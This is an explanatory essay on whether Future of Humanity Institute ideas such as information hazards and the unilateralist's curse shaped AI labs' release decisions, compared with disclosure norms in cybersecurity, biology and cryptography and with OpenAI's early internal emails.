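# The influence of Future of Humanity Institute ideas on AI release decisions and governance bodies

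## Three ideas from Oxford and how to test their influence

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied existential risk, artificial intelligence and other questions about humanity's long-term future. Its members developed or promoted three ideas about knowledge that could do harm: information hazards, the unilateralist's curse and differential technological development. Since the late 2010s, AI companies have sometimes delayed a model, limited who may use it or kept parts of it private, and some of the reasons they gave resemble these ideas. The ideas may have changed what the companies did, or people with other reasons, such as protecting a product or following computer security practice, may have used FHI's work to describe those reasons in a respectable way.

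The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. The first grant covered three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that the early institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines more intelligent than people. Staff peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic. FHI organized the workshop behind a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and in 2021 its AI governance team left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By then the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising.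 FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom sets aside the harm done by false information. He classifies the hazards by how the information spreads and by the kind of harm it does. For example, the genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, the general idea that fission could be used to make a bomb is an idea hazard, and drawing an enemy's attention to information already in a library is an attention hazard.

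The paper argues for secrecy much less than its title might suggest. Bostrom puts policy outside its scope. He writes that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may be so large that society still produces and shares too little of it. Where some response makes sense, he suggests milder measures than censorship, such as investing less in certain research or carefully choosing the format in which information is shared. If the danger lies in partial information, the remedy may be to publish more. He warns that clumsy suppression draws attention to the secret and that rules restricting information have often served special interests. He ends by describing two attitudes without choosing between them. One is that outsiders should help decide which fields to promote or impede, and the other is a commitment to free inquiry that accepts the resulting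 harm.

Bostrom's definition gives a lab a name for the worry and a reason to look for it, but doesn't determine whether a particular model should be released. A lab that reads Bostrom and then withholds a model has therefore made its own judgement that, in this case, the harm outweighs the good.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the step is taken too often, because whoever is most optimistic about it can go ahead even if the others object.

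Suppose several labs could each publish the same dangerous result, and the true value of publishing, counting everyone's gains and losses, is −1 on some scale. The labs don't know this value. Each estimates it with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and publishes if its estimate is positive. That requires an error above +1, which has probability 0.16. A lone lab therefore makes the right choice with probability 0.84. Five labs all do so with probability 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, so the chance that at least one publishes is 0.58. With ten labs it is 0.82. In general, if each of *N* labs errs with probability *p*, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

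Nobody in this example is greedy or careless, and the labs' estimates are right on average. But the most optimistic estimate, not the average, determines whether the model is released. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates a prize wins it and overpays.

Two of the assumptions matter when applying the numbers to AI companies. The first is that the labs err independently. If all five made exactly the same error, they would behave like a single lab, and the probability would fall from 0.58 to 0.16. Real labs hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so 0.58 is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The second assumption is that every lab cares only about the common good. If a company publishes early to win customers or attract recruits, those motives explain its decision without the curse.

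Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, which says that an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the excess. They describe three ways to do this.

- **Talking.** The labs pool their data and reasoning and try to agree. This can fail, because people often still disagree once they have all the facts, and because telling the others may itself be the dangerous disclosure.
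- **Discounting one's own view.** Each lab asks what publishing would be worth on the supposition that it is the most optimistic of all the labs that could do it. If the true values of such projects scatter around zero with standard deviation 1, four labs should each publish only when their estimate exceeds 1. In the example, that cuts the chance of a bad publication by four labs from about 0.50 to 0.09. The price is modest: if publishing were really worth +1, the chance that somebody does it would drop from near certainty to 0.94.
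- **Deferring to the group.** A lab may keep its opinion but let a law, a custom or a majority vote settle what it does. With five labs voting, the probability of publication in the example is 0.03. Even a rule that only the tallest person decides, which the three philosophers offer half in jest, brings it down to 0.16. Where the labs cannot communicate, each can guess how a vote would go and follow the guess.

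An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also recommends building institutions that make such situations rarer. That recommendation is the most direct link between the theory and later governance bodies. The curse can also occur in reverse: if every member of a group must consent, the most pessimistic member decides and the group acts too rarely. A body that gave each lab a veto over publication would therefore replace a bias towards publishing with a bias against it.

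The three philosophers raise the main objection themselves. They concede it is "not at all clear" that following the principle would have done good in the past, since dissenters and mavericks started much of what people now count as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. They reply that unilateral successes may be more memorable than unilateral failures, and that the vote could include outsiders, who might have backed Ellsberg. They add that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting an excessive deference to authority that has since faded, at least in science. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats the concession as the most important point in the paper. The replies show that the curse could be real even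 if acting alone has mostly turned out well, but they leave open how much weight a particular lab should give it.

For AI, a more useful limit on the argument came from inside the institute. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions already correct for it. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since years of trials exist to catch the problem. Armstrong thinks the curse matters where such protection is missing, as with small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated areas and new technologies. He adds that rare disasters leave little data, so people's estimates differ widely, which makes the curse worse. In the model, doubling the standard deviation of the errors likewise raises the figure for five labs from 0.58 to 0.84.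 Armstrong says large technology companies ought to take the curse into account when they launch a product. He counts future AI, though not the AI of 2016, among the cases that call for extra caution.

### Differential technological development

The oldest of the three ideas is to hold back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of others. Bostrom introduced it before the institute existed, in *Existential Risks* (2002), when he was working at Yale, according to Oxford's archive record of the paper. He reasons that if a technology is feasible and profitable, someone will probably break a ban on it, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, his approach means promoting vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs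 while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

A lab applying the idea to publication would ask which of two findings to release first, or which project to work on at all. It might publish a way to detect a type of attack before it publishes the attack, or put its best people on defensive tools. Bostrom considers work neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless countries he would call responsible do it.

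How the idea applies to AI as a whole is less clear than its later reputation among people who worry about AI suggests. In the same passage, Bostrom argues that getting superintelligence early is desirable because it could help manage other risks, such as dangerous nanotechnology, and because its own dangers will have to be faced at some point anyway. A company could therefore cite the idea to justify racing ahead as easily as waiting, depending on which technology it considers protective. The underlying thought also predates 2002. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make conquest impractical.

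### What a lab publishes

A trained AI model is a computer program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the program performs well. A lab that publishes its work can release up to four things.

- The **paper** describes the design, the training method and the results. A skilled team with enough computing power can often repeat the work from it.
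- The **code** saves that team much of the engineering.
- The **data** are the text, images or other material from which the model learned.
- The **weights** are the finished product. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines without paying for the training, and can alter it, for instance by training away its refusals.

A lab can correct a paper or stop updating its code, but it can't recall weights that strangers have copied. An open-weight release, in which anyone can download the model's parameters, is therefore the closest match to the irreversible case, where the unilateralist's curse is strongest. Bostrom's categories of information hazard also distinguish the parts of a release reasonably well. Weights resemble a data hazard, a paper carries ideas, and rivals may learn where to look from the announcement of a new capability, even if the lab releases nothing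 else.

Before these debates began, machine-learning researchers commonly put their papers online for free, often with code, and compared methods on shared datasets. This let others check results and build on them. It also helped the researchers, whose careers depended on being first and being read. Companies that wanted to hire them generally let them publish. Bostrom opens his 2011 paper with the broader culture's "commonly held presumption in favor of knowledge", and he and his co-authors observe in 2016 that scientists are honoured for originality and priority.

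Because publishing was the default, a lab that published had no reason to explain itself, while one that held back usually had to give a reason. Explanations that cite risk are therefore concentrated around decisions to hold back. A researcher who read Bostrom and quietly dropped a project would have left no public trace, so a search of public statements could miss real influence and overstate the importance of what companies chose to announce.

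### What the institute claims for itself

Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. In the institute's final report, he lists information hazards, the unilateralist's curse and differential technological development among basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" that have since become almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. However, his own footnote dates differential technological development to 2002, three years before FHI was founded. The statement FHI left on its website says more cautiously that the institute "was involved in the germination" of a range of ideas, including information hazards and the curse. That list does not include differential technological development, and the statement marks the 2002 paper as "pre-FHI".

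Sandberg writes, in a single sentence, that FHI researchers helped other organizations think through their policies on information hazards and their approach to particular ones. This is his most relevant claim for release decisions. There is no special reason to doubt it, and if true, it describes a more concrete channel of influence than a published paper. But he gives no names or dates, and he credits the institute with advice rather than with any decision, so the claim can't be used to show that a given lab held back a given model.

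He describes his account as his own perspective and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". He also says that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that outside associates often did most of the work of building the field. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, draws on interviews and includes criticism of Bostrom's management. It appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. Both accounts are good sources for who worked at the institute and who visited it, but their ties to the institute or its funder make them weaker evidence of how much its ideas mattered.

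### Four questions about any decision

An idea had *causal influence* on a decision if the decision would probably have been different, or would have come later, without it. *Later rationalization* is when people use the idea to explain a decision they made for other reasons. Many of the interesting cases fall between the two, where an idea was one reason among several or affected the form of a release but not whether it happened.

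Political scientists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a doctrine or belief changed a government's policy. One of their methods is process tracing, on which Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel edited a volume. It means reconstructing a single case step by step and looking for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. In the scheme set out in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, an explanation must pass "hoop" tests to remain plausible. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly supports an explanation without excluding others, and passing a "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice. It is probably even rarer for AI companies, because they keep most of their deliberations private.

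Four questions adapt the method to decisions about releasing AI.

**Did the decision-makers know the idea beforehand?** This is a hoop test. If neither they nor anyone who advised them knew the idea, it cannot have influenced them. The dates rule out very little. *Information Hazards* circulated as a draft in 2009, two years before publication, and the paper on the unilateralist's curse by Bostrom and colleagues was available as a working paper in 2013, although the journal version went online only in January 2016. Personal links to FHI are also easy to find. Ough reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind visited the institute, that Elon Musk gave it money, that Sam Altman praised *Superintelligence*, and that Jan Leike, later head of alignment at OpenAI, had worked there. But knowing one of Bostrom's books does not mean applying his paper on information hazards to a product launch. Many people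 in AI would pass this test for decisions on which FHI had no effect.

**Does the idea appear, by name or in substance, in records made at the time?** A memo written before the decision that assesses the release in these terms would be nearly conclusive evidence. The idea need not be named, since busy people rarely cite sources for their reasons, but the record should then contain the distinctive part of the idea. Concern that somebody might misuse a model is far too common to indicate Oxford's influence. The unilateralist's curse is easier to recognize, because a lab applying it would lower its confidence in its own judgement on the ground that others who could have published have not. For differential technological development, the sign would be choosing one project over another because it helps defenders more than attackers.

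**Would other motives have sufficed?** Keeping a model's weights private protects a trade secret, lets a company charge for access, and limits legal exposure. A dramatic warning about the model may also attract publicity. Because caution and self-interest often lead to the same decision, the informative cases are those where they conflict, as when a company gives up revenue by withholding something it could have sold. Even then, the lab may have been following an older custom from computer security or biology. To show that the idea mattered, one has to argue that these other motives alone would have led to a different decision, a later one, or a different form of release.

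**When did the company first explain its decision in these terms?** If it talked about information hazards before or when it made the decision, the idea may have influenced it. If the phrase first appeared two years later, in a retrospective or a reply to critics, it is more likely a rationalization. This test is imperfect because people sometimes reveal their true reasons late, and a public statement on the day of release may already be a polished justification.

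Citations and shared vocabulary are the easiest evidence to collect, but they do badly on these tests. A citation shows that one of the authors knew a work by the time the paper was finished. The authors may not have made the decision, or they may have added the reference afterwards to connect the decision to existing literature. Terms spread even more easily, especially among people who change jobs between institutes and companies. Using the term "information hazard" also doesn't necessarily show concern for the public. Bostrom's typology includes an *intellectual property hazard*, the risk that a rival firm obtains one's secrets, so an executive guarding a commercial advantage could use the term correctly.

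People who read FHI papers may also have been cautious about AI beforehand. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, points out that ideas are unusually hard to measure and often go together with other possible causes. Someone already anxious about powerful AI is more likely to read Bostrom, join a lab that advertises its concern for safety, and favour a cautious release. The reading and the caution would then appear together even if the reading had changed nothing. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, notes that nobody can observe the thinking of the individuals involved. This problem also weakens the sceptics' case, since a company that never mentions FHI may still employ people who absorbed its arguments years before and no longer remember where they came from.

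## Older models of restraint in cybersecurity, biology and cryptography

Scientists and engineers were arguing about whether to publish dangerous findings decades before FHI existed. People in computer security, biology and cryptography each developed their own ways of withholding information, and an AI lab could have copied any of them without knowing Bostrom's work. The methods differ in what is withheld, for how long and on whose authority, so a lab's practices should show which field it copied, if any.

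### Software flaws and the disclosure deadline

Someone who finds a security flaw in a widely used program has to decide whom to tell. Supporters of *full disclosure* tell everyone at once, with enough detail to reproduce the attack. In their experience, software makers often ignored private reports, or threatened the people who sent them, and acted only when customers complained. Publication also lets users protect themselves against attackers who may already know about the flaw, for example by switching off the faulty feature. The Bugtraq mailing list, which started in 1993, became a main outlet for such reports. Critics object that criminals read the reports too, and get a working method of attack before anyone has a fix. In 2001, after several worms had spread through flaws in Microsoft's products, Scott Culp of the company's security response team called the practice "information anarchy".

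Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and the public later. This needs a deadline, because without the threat of publicity the maker can postpone the repair indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has since 2014 generally allowed 90 days from the day it reports a flaw. If the maker releases a patch in time, Project Zero has since 2021 waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes anyway, although a maker that has nearly finished can get up to 14 extra days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

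A disclosure deadline is a threat to publish a flaw, so the finder sometimes has to publish before a patch is released. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, and Microsoft complained that customers might suffer.

Coordinated disclosure depends on a patch. Publishing a flaw before a patch exists may help attackers more than anyone else. Once users can install the patch, publication gives them a reason to do so quickly, and secrecy achieves little because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what changed. The practice is harder to sustain when a patch is hard to make. Researchers reported Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors, in 2017, and the companies involved kept them secret for about seven months while they prepared partial fixes.

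The disclosure analogy fits some AI cases but not others. A lab whose model finds flaws in a web browser can tell the browser's maker and wait for a fix, but no company can issue a fix that protects readers from convincing propaganda written by a model. The terminology of disclosure has spread to AI more easily than the process itself. The security field used the term "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft proposed "coordinated disclosure" in 2010, partly because the older name implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. OpenAI still used the older name for GPT-2's limited release in 2019.

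### Biology: from experiments to papers and back

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference in California in February 1975, where the participants agreed on conditions for resuming. Asilomar is a popular precedent in discussions of AI, but it is an imperfect one for release decisions because the organizers were mainly worried about accidents and kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the pause applied to experiments rather than publication.

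Publication became a concern after two papers, on mousepox in 2001 and poliovirus in 2002, that some people thought could help others make biological weapons. In 2003 a group of journals agreed to screen submissions for such material and to seek outside advice. The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing* records that in 2007 the board identified seven types of "dual-use research of concern", meaning well-intended research whose results could also do serious harm.

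The hardest test came in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent papers to *Science* and *Nature* showing that the bird flu virus H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. According to board members Berns and Casadevall (2012), the US government asked the board to consider the risks and benefits of communicating the results. In December the board advised the journals to print the basic result without the methods or details. In a statement that appears in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (2012), the members cited a duty to do no harm but accepted that alerting the world to the threat had clear benefits.

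Redaction made sense only if the people who needed the details, such as vaccine developers and those who monitor flu in birds, could still get them, but the plan to give them access failed. According to *Great Expectations*, an article on the ethics of the affair, the Netherlands and the United States lacked the common oversight needed to send the details to vetted parties, and someone might have leaked them online anyway. Imperiale (2012), a microbiologist on the board, writes that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told it that selective sharing was unworkable. The board then had to choose between full publication and none. By then the two teams had revised their papers and said publicly that the viruses were less lethal than first reported. In March 2012 the board backed publication, unanimously for one paper and by a split vote for the other.

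The board seems to have reversed its advice at least partly because it had lost its middle option, so the reversal is not clear evidence that it found the details harmless. AI labs often have a middle option, since customers can use a hosted model without holding its weights. The Partnership on AI's *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020) retold the story for AI researchers.

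The rules that followed moved the review earlier. According to Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, officials wanted to avoid another case in which nobody raised concerns until a paper was ready to print. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the work they funded on listed pathogens and toxins for seven types of experiment, and a 2014 policy gave universities similar duties. Later in 2014, the government paused funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments. It lifted the pause in 2017, after creating a separate review for the riskiest proposals.

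US policy changed again in July 2026. The new policy followed a 2025 order by President Trump against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a pathogen hazardous new properties. Salgado (2026), in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, describing it as the first explicit federal prohibition on such research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, gives the main terms:

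- The government will not fund seven categories of work at all. Earlier policies mostly required extra review.
- The rules appear to cover all pathogens, where earlier ones used lists or a test of pandemic potential.
- An independent board replaces review by the agency that provides the money.
- Violators can lose federal funding and face a ban of up to five years on new life-science grants.

Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to issue detailed guidance. Forty projects that the government had suspended in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, stayed on hold. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to chill all research on infectious disease. The penalties work through federal funding,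 so extending the rules to privately funded research would require an act of Congress. A similar policy would do little to constrain an AI company that pays for its own research.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

Until the mid-1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had little competition from universities. Then academics at Stanford and MIT published methods that let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' association IEEE, warning that papers at its upcoming conference might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private member, and the agency denied asking him to write. Stanford's Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself that October so that the students would not bear the legal risk. The next year the government imposed a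 secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew it after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group of academics and an NSA representative. In February 1981, the group proposed a voluntary scheme in which authors would send their manuscripts to the agency around the time they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask authors to make changes or not to publish, and an advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could still refuse. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that businesses and private citizens needed good cryptography too, and that restraint would weaken the research that produced it.

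Some researchers submitted papers, and by most accounts the agency seldom objected. The scheme never had legal force and gradually became less important, while academic cryptography grew into a large open field. A 1985 presidential directive adopted the broader principle that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that any exceptions should be made through formal classification.

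Such restraint could be fragile. In 1989, the NSA objected to the publication of a paper by Ralph Merkle, who by then worked at Xerox, and the company held it back. Copies were already circulating among academics, and John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained one and posted it online. This comes close to the unilateralist's curse, although Gilmore objected to the secrecy itself and had probably not simply overestimated the value of one paper. Review by an intelligence agency also has a separate weakness. The agency may be unable to explain its objection without revealing what it knows, so the author can't tell a good reason from a bad one. This problem became relevant again in 2026, when AI labs restricted access to their own cryptographic findings.

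### What FHI borrowed

Bostrom and his co-authors took many of their examples and some of their remedies from these fields. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom describes DNA synthesis machines becoming cheaper and more widely available while the genomes of very dangerous pathogens are public. He also discusses the Manhattan Project physicists and argues that later scientists, who know what happened, have less excuse for ignoring the consequences of their work.

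The paper on the curse draws even more heavily on biology. Bostrom and colleagues treat the 1974 moratorium and the journals' 2003 agreement as practical ways to lift the curse. They count gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, among the technologies where the curse could arise, through the release of an organism or publication of the method. They also take an example from nuclear history, the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Perhaps four governments knew it and kept it secret until *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and printed it in 1979. In the notes to their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues trace the journals' agreement to the mousepox and poliovirus papers and report that the procedure was used again for the H5N1 studies. The draft's bibliography also lists an article on full disclosure by the security expert Bruce Schneier, but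 the text doesn't refer to it and the 2016 version leaves it out.

Biologists practised collective restraint long before anyone at FHI explained why it might be wise. An AI lab that submits a decision to an outside board may be imitating biologists directly or following FHI's advice to do what they did.

Bostrom was using the term "information hazard" by 2009, and it appeared early in the H5N1 dispute. *Ferretting out fearsome flu*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog from around December 2011, apparently by Sandberg, calls the flu results a "fine example" of one. It nevertheless describes the hazard as "not enormous", because the method was old and terrorists were unlikely to choose flu. It mainly recommends an international system for reviewing risky work before it begins, which some biologists also wanted.

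FHI's most direct contribution to the field came later, with *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), which applies Bostrom's definition to real disputes. Four of the five authors were at FHI, and the fifth was Gronvall. They reject a simple choice between openness and secrecy, because the danger of a finding depends on who might use it. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, they could probably rediscover an easy result themselves, so publishing it adds little risk. If they are numerous and unskilled, the same result may supply a step that most of them would never have managed. Publicity can also do harm by itself. The authors note that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

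Their most instructive case is a supposed new type of botulinum toxin, which scientists reported in 2013. The discoverers withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no existing antitoxin was thought to work against it. Security researchers similarly withhold details of a software flaw that has no patch. But they can tell the software's maker in confidence, and there was no equivalent party to tell about the toxin. Withholding the sequence excluded laboratories that might have developed a treatment. When other groups later obtained the organism, their tests contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins failed. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

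They offer three principles:

- **Anticipate the hazard before doing the work.** They suggest asking how much a finding would add to what is already widely available, and whether it supplies the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project.
- **Estimate how much the finding helps good and bad actors.** The worst plausible outcome matters here, so they think mousepox, with its implications for smallpox, called for a stronger case for disclosure than the toxin did.
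- **Disclose in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.** That may mean checking who gets access, or publishing without drawing attention to the possible misuse.

The first principle is largely what biosecurity officials had wanted since the H5N1 dispute. The third is close to differential technological development, but applies to information instead of technology.

Others in the field have taken up the term "information hazard". *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security*, from 2023, applies it to knowledge that could help someone engineer harmful organisms. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, guidance from 2024 for people who find gaps in the screening of DNA orders, warns that demonstrating a gap with real biological material may worsen an information hazard. These examples show that specialists use the term, but they are weak evidence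 that it changed what biologists publish. US policy still uses its own terms, dual-use and gain-of-function research.

### Leaving viruses out of a model

Biologists who build AI models have applied their field's restraint directly. The AI model Evo 2 learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA by predicting the next letter, roughly as a language model learns from text. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization, released it in February 2025 with Nvidia and several Californian universities. The team published the weights, code and training data.

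The developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) cites "potential ethics and safety risks" and says the team made sure the model would not give useful answers to queries about these pathogens. It credits Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine, and her laboratory with helping to develop the model responsibly. The announcement uses none of FHI's terms.

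ScienceBlog reports that when the team tested the model, it did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses, and attempts to make it produce harmful viral proteins gave sequences that the team called "effectively random". *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that the exclusion also weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, which medical researchers might want. The exclusion is also unlikely to be permanent. The weights are open and many viral genomes are public, so a skilled group could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

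*Protein Set Transformer* lists similar limits on Evo 2's predecessor, Evo, on the protein model ESM3-open and on the public server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. ESM3-open's developers filtered out viruses and "select agents", the US government's term for pathogens and toxins under special control. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model built to study viruses, so its training data still included them. The paper argues that the risk was low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training set infect humans.

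Biosecurity practice explains all of this without any influence from FHI. The developers defined the danger in biological categories and acted before training, much as US policy now intervenes before an experiment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked on Evo 2's design during a sabbatical, so the team had a personal link to a lab where people knew FHI's ideas. But Arc's account does not connect him with the decision about viruses.

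### What each origin predicts

If a lab took its restraint from one of these traditions, its statements, procedures and choice of advisers should show it.

| Origin | Words | Procedure | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Vulnerability, patch, responsible or coordinated disclosure | Warn those who can fix the problem, set a date, then publish | Security researchers and software makers |
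| Biology | Dual use, biosecurity, agents of concern | Review work before it starts, or remove dangerous material | Biologists, public-health officials, review boards |
| Cryptography | National security, classification, export control | Show findings to a government agency before publication | Intelligence officials and cryptographers |
| FHI | Information hazard, unilateralist's curse, differential technological development | Give weight to other labs' judgements, and favour protective work | AI governance researchers and philosophers |

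A lab's vocabulary is the weakest evidence of where its ideas about restraint came from, because people have deliberately mixed these traditions. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which came out of FHI's workshop, urged AI researchers to look for best practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, likewise refers them to nuclear research, the life sciences and cryptography. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, draw on biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology to advise AI labs, and cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason to restrict what labs share. A lab that talks about responsible disclosure could therefore have picked up the idea from a security engineer or from someone at FHI.

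Labs are less likely to borrow procedures by accident. A lab that follows security practice should be able to name who is preparing a defence, and should release the material once the defence is ready or the deadline passes. If it withholds a model without setting a release date and nobody is working on a fix, security practice doesn't explain the decision, whatever the lab calls it. A lab that follows the biology model would name categories of danger and start its review before training. One that follows the NSA scheme would consult the government privately and give the public few reasons. The most distinctive sign of FHI's influence is still a lab deferring to other labs that could have released a similar model and did not.

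## OpenAI's turn away from openness, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", Fortune (2015) reported that day, and the lab promised to share any patents with the world. In April 2018, before it had built a model that it considered too dangerous to release, OpenAI announced that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

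Most of the evidence about this change comes from a legal dispute. Elon Musk, who co-founded the lab and provided much of its early money, left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the lab's non-profit mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts. OpenAI responded by publishing emails, and the court released many more. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects those available by late 2024, and the 2026 trial added others. Each side chose emails that helped its case, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of motives than anything the founders said in court.

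### Reservations before the launch

Altman's private plans always allowed for withholding some work. In June 2015 he proposed to Musk that a small governing group have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all." In October Altman suggested a safety board, starting with the two of them, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Employment contracts would mention the rule. Musk objected to other parts of the proposed structure but didn't comment on this one.

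Requiring a board's approval for risky decisions would stop one enthusiastic researcher from releasing something alone, which is the unilateralist's curse within a single lab, but it wouldn't stop other labs. Altman had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by then, but such approval is also ordinary corporate practice, and he doesn't mention the curse in his emails.

The founders also had a safety argument for openness. Musk feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, would control advanced AI by itself, and he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind" as a contrast to DeepMind. Brockman later said that if many AI systems had similar abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The founders had to weigh the danger of leaving AI with one company against the danger of spreading it too widely, and in their public announcement they put much more emphasis on the first.

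### The emails of 2 January 2016

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk received an email complaining that he and his colleagues were praising open-source AI in interviews as if it would solve the safety problem. The sender called their approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay that the blog Slate Star Codex had published on 17 December. OpenAI hid the sender's name when it released the thread in 2024, but the trial version, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

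Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever replied within the hour. He read the essay as being about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves far beyond human ability. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He therefore expected that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the technology advanced. He took the word "Open" in the lab's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

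Only 59 minutes passed between Hassabis's email and Musk's answer. Sutskever was probably stating a view he already held, especially since Altman had been planning limits on release since the previous summer. The emails are therefore weak evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind, but they show that OpenAI worried about dangerous knowledge from the beginning.

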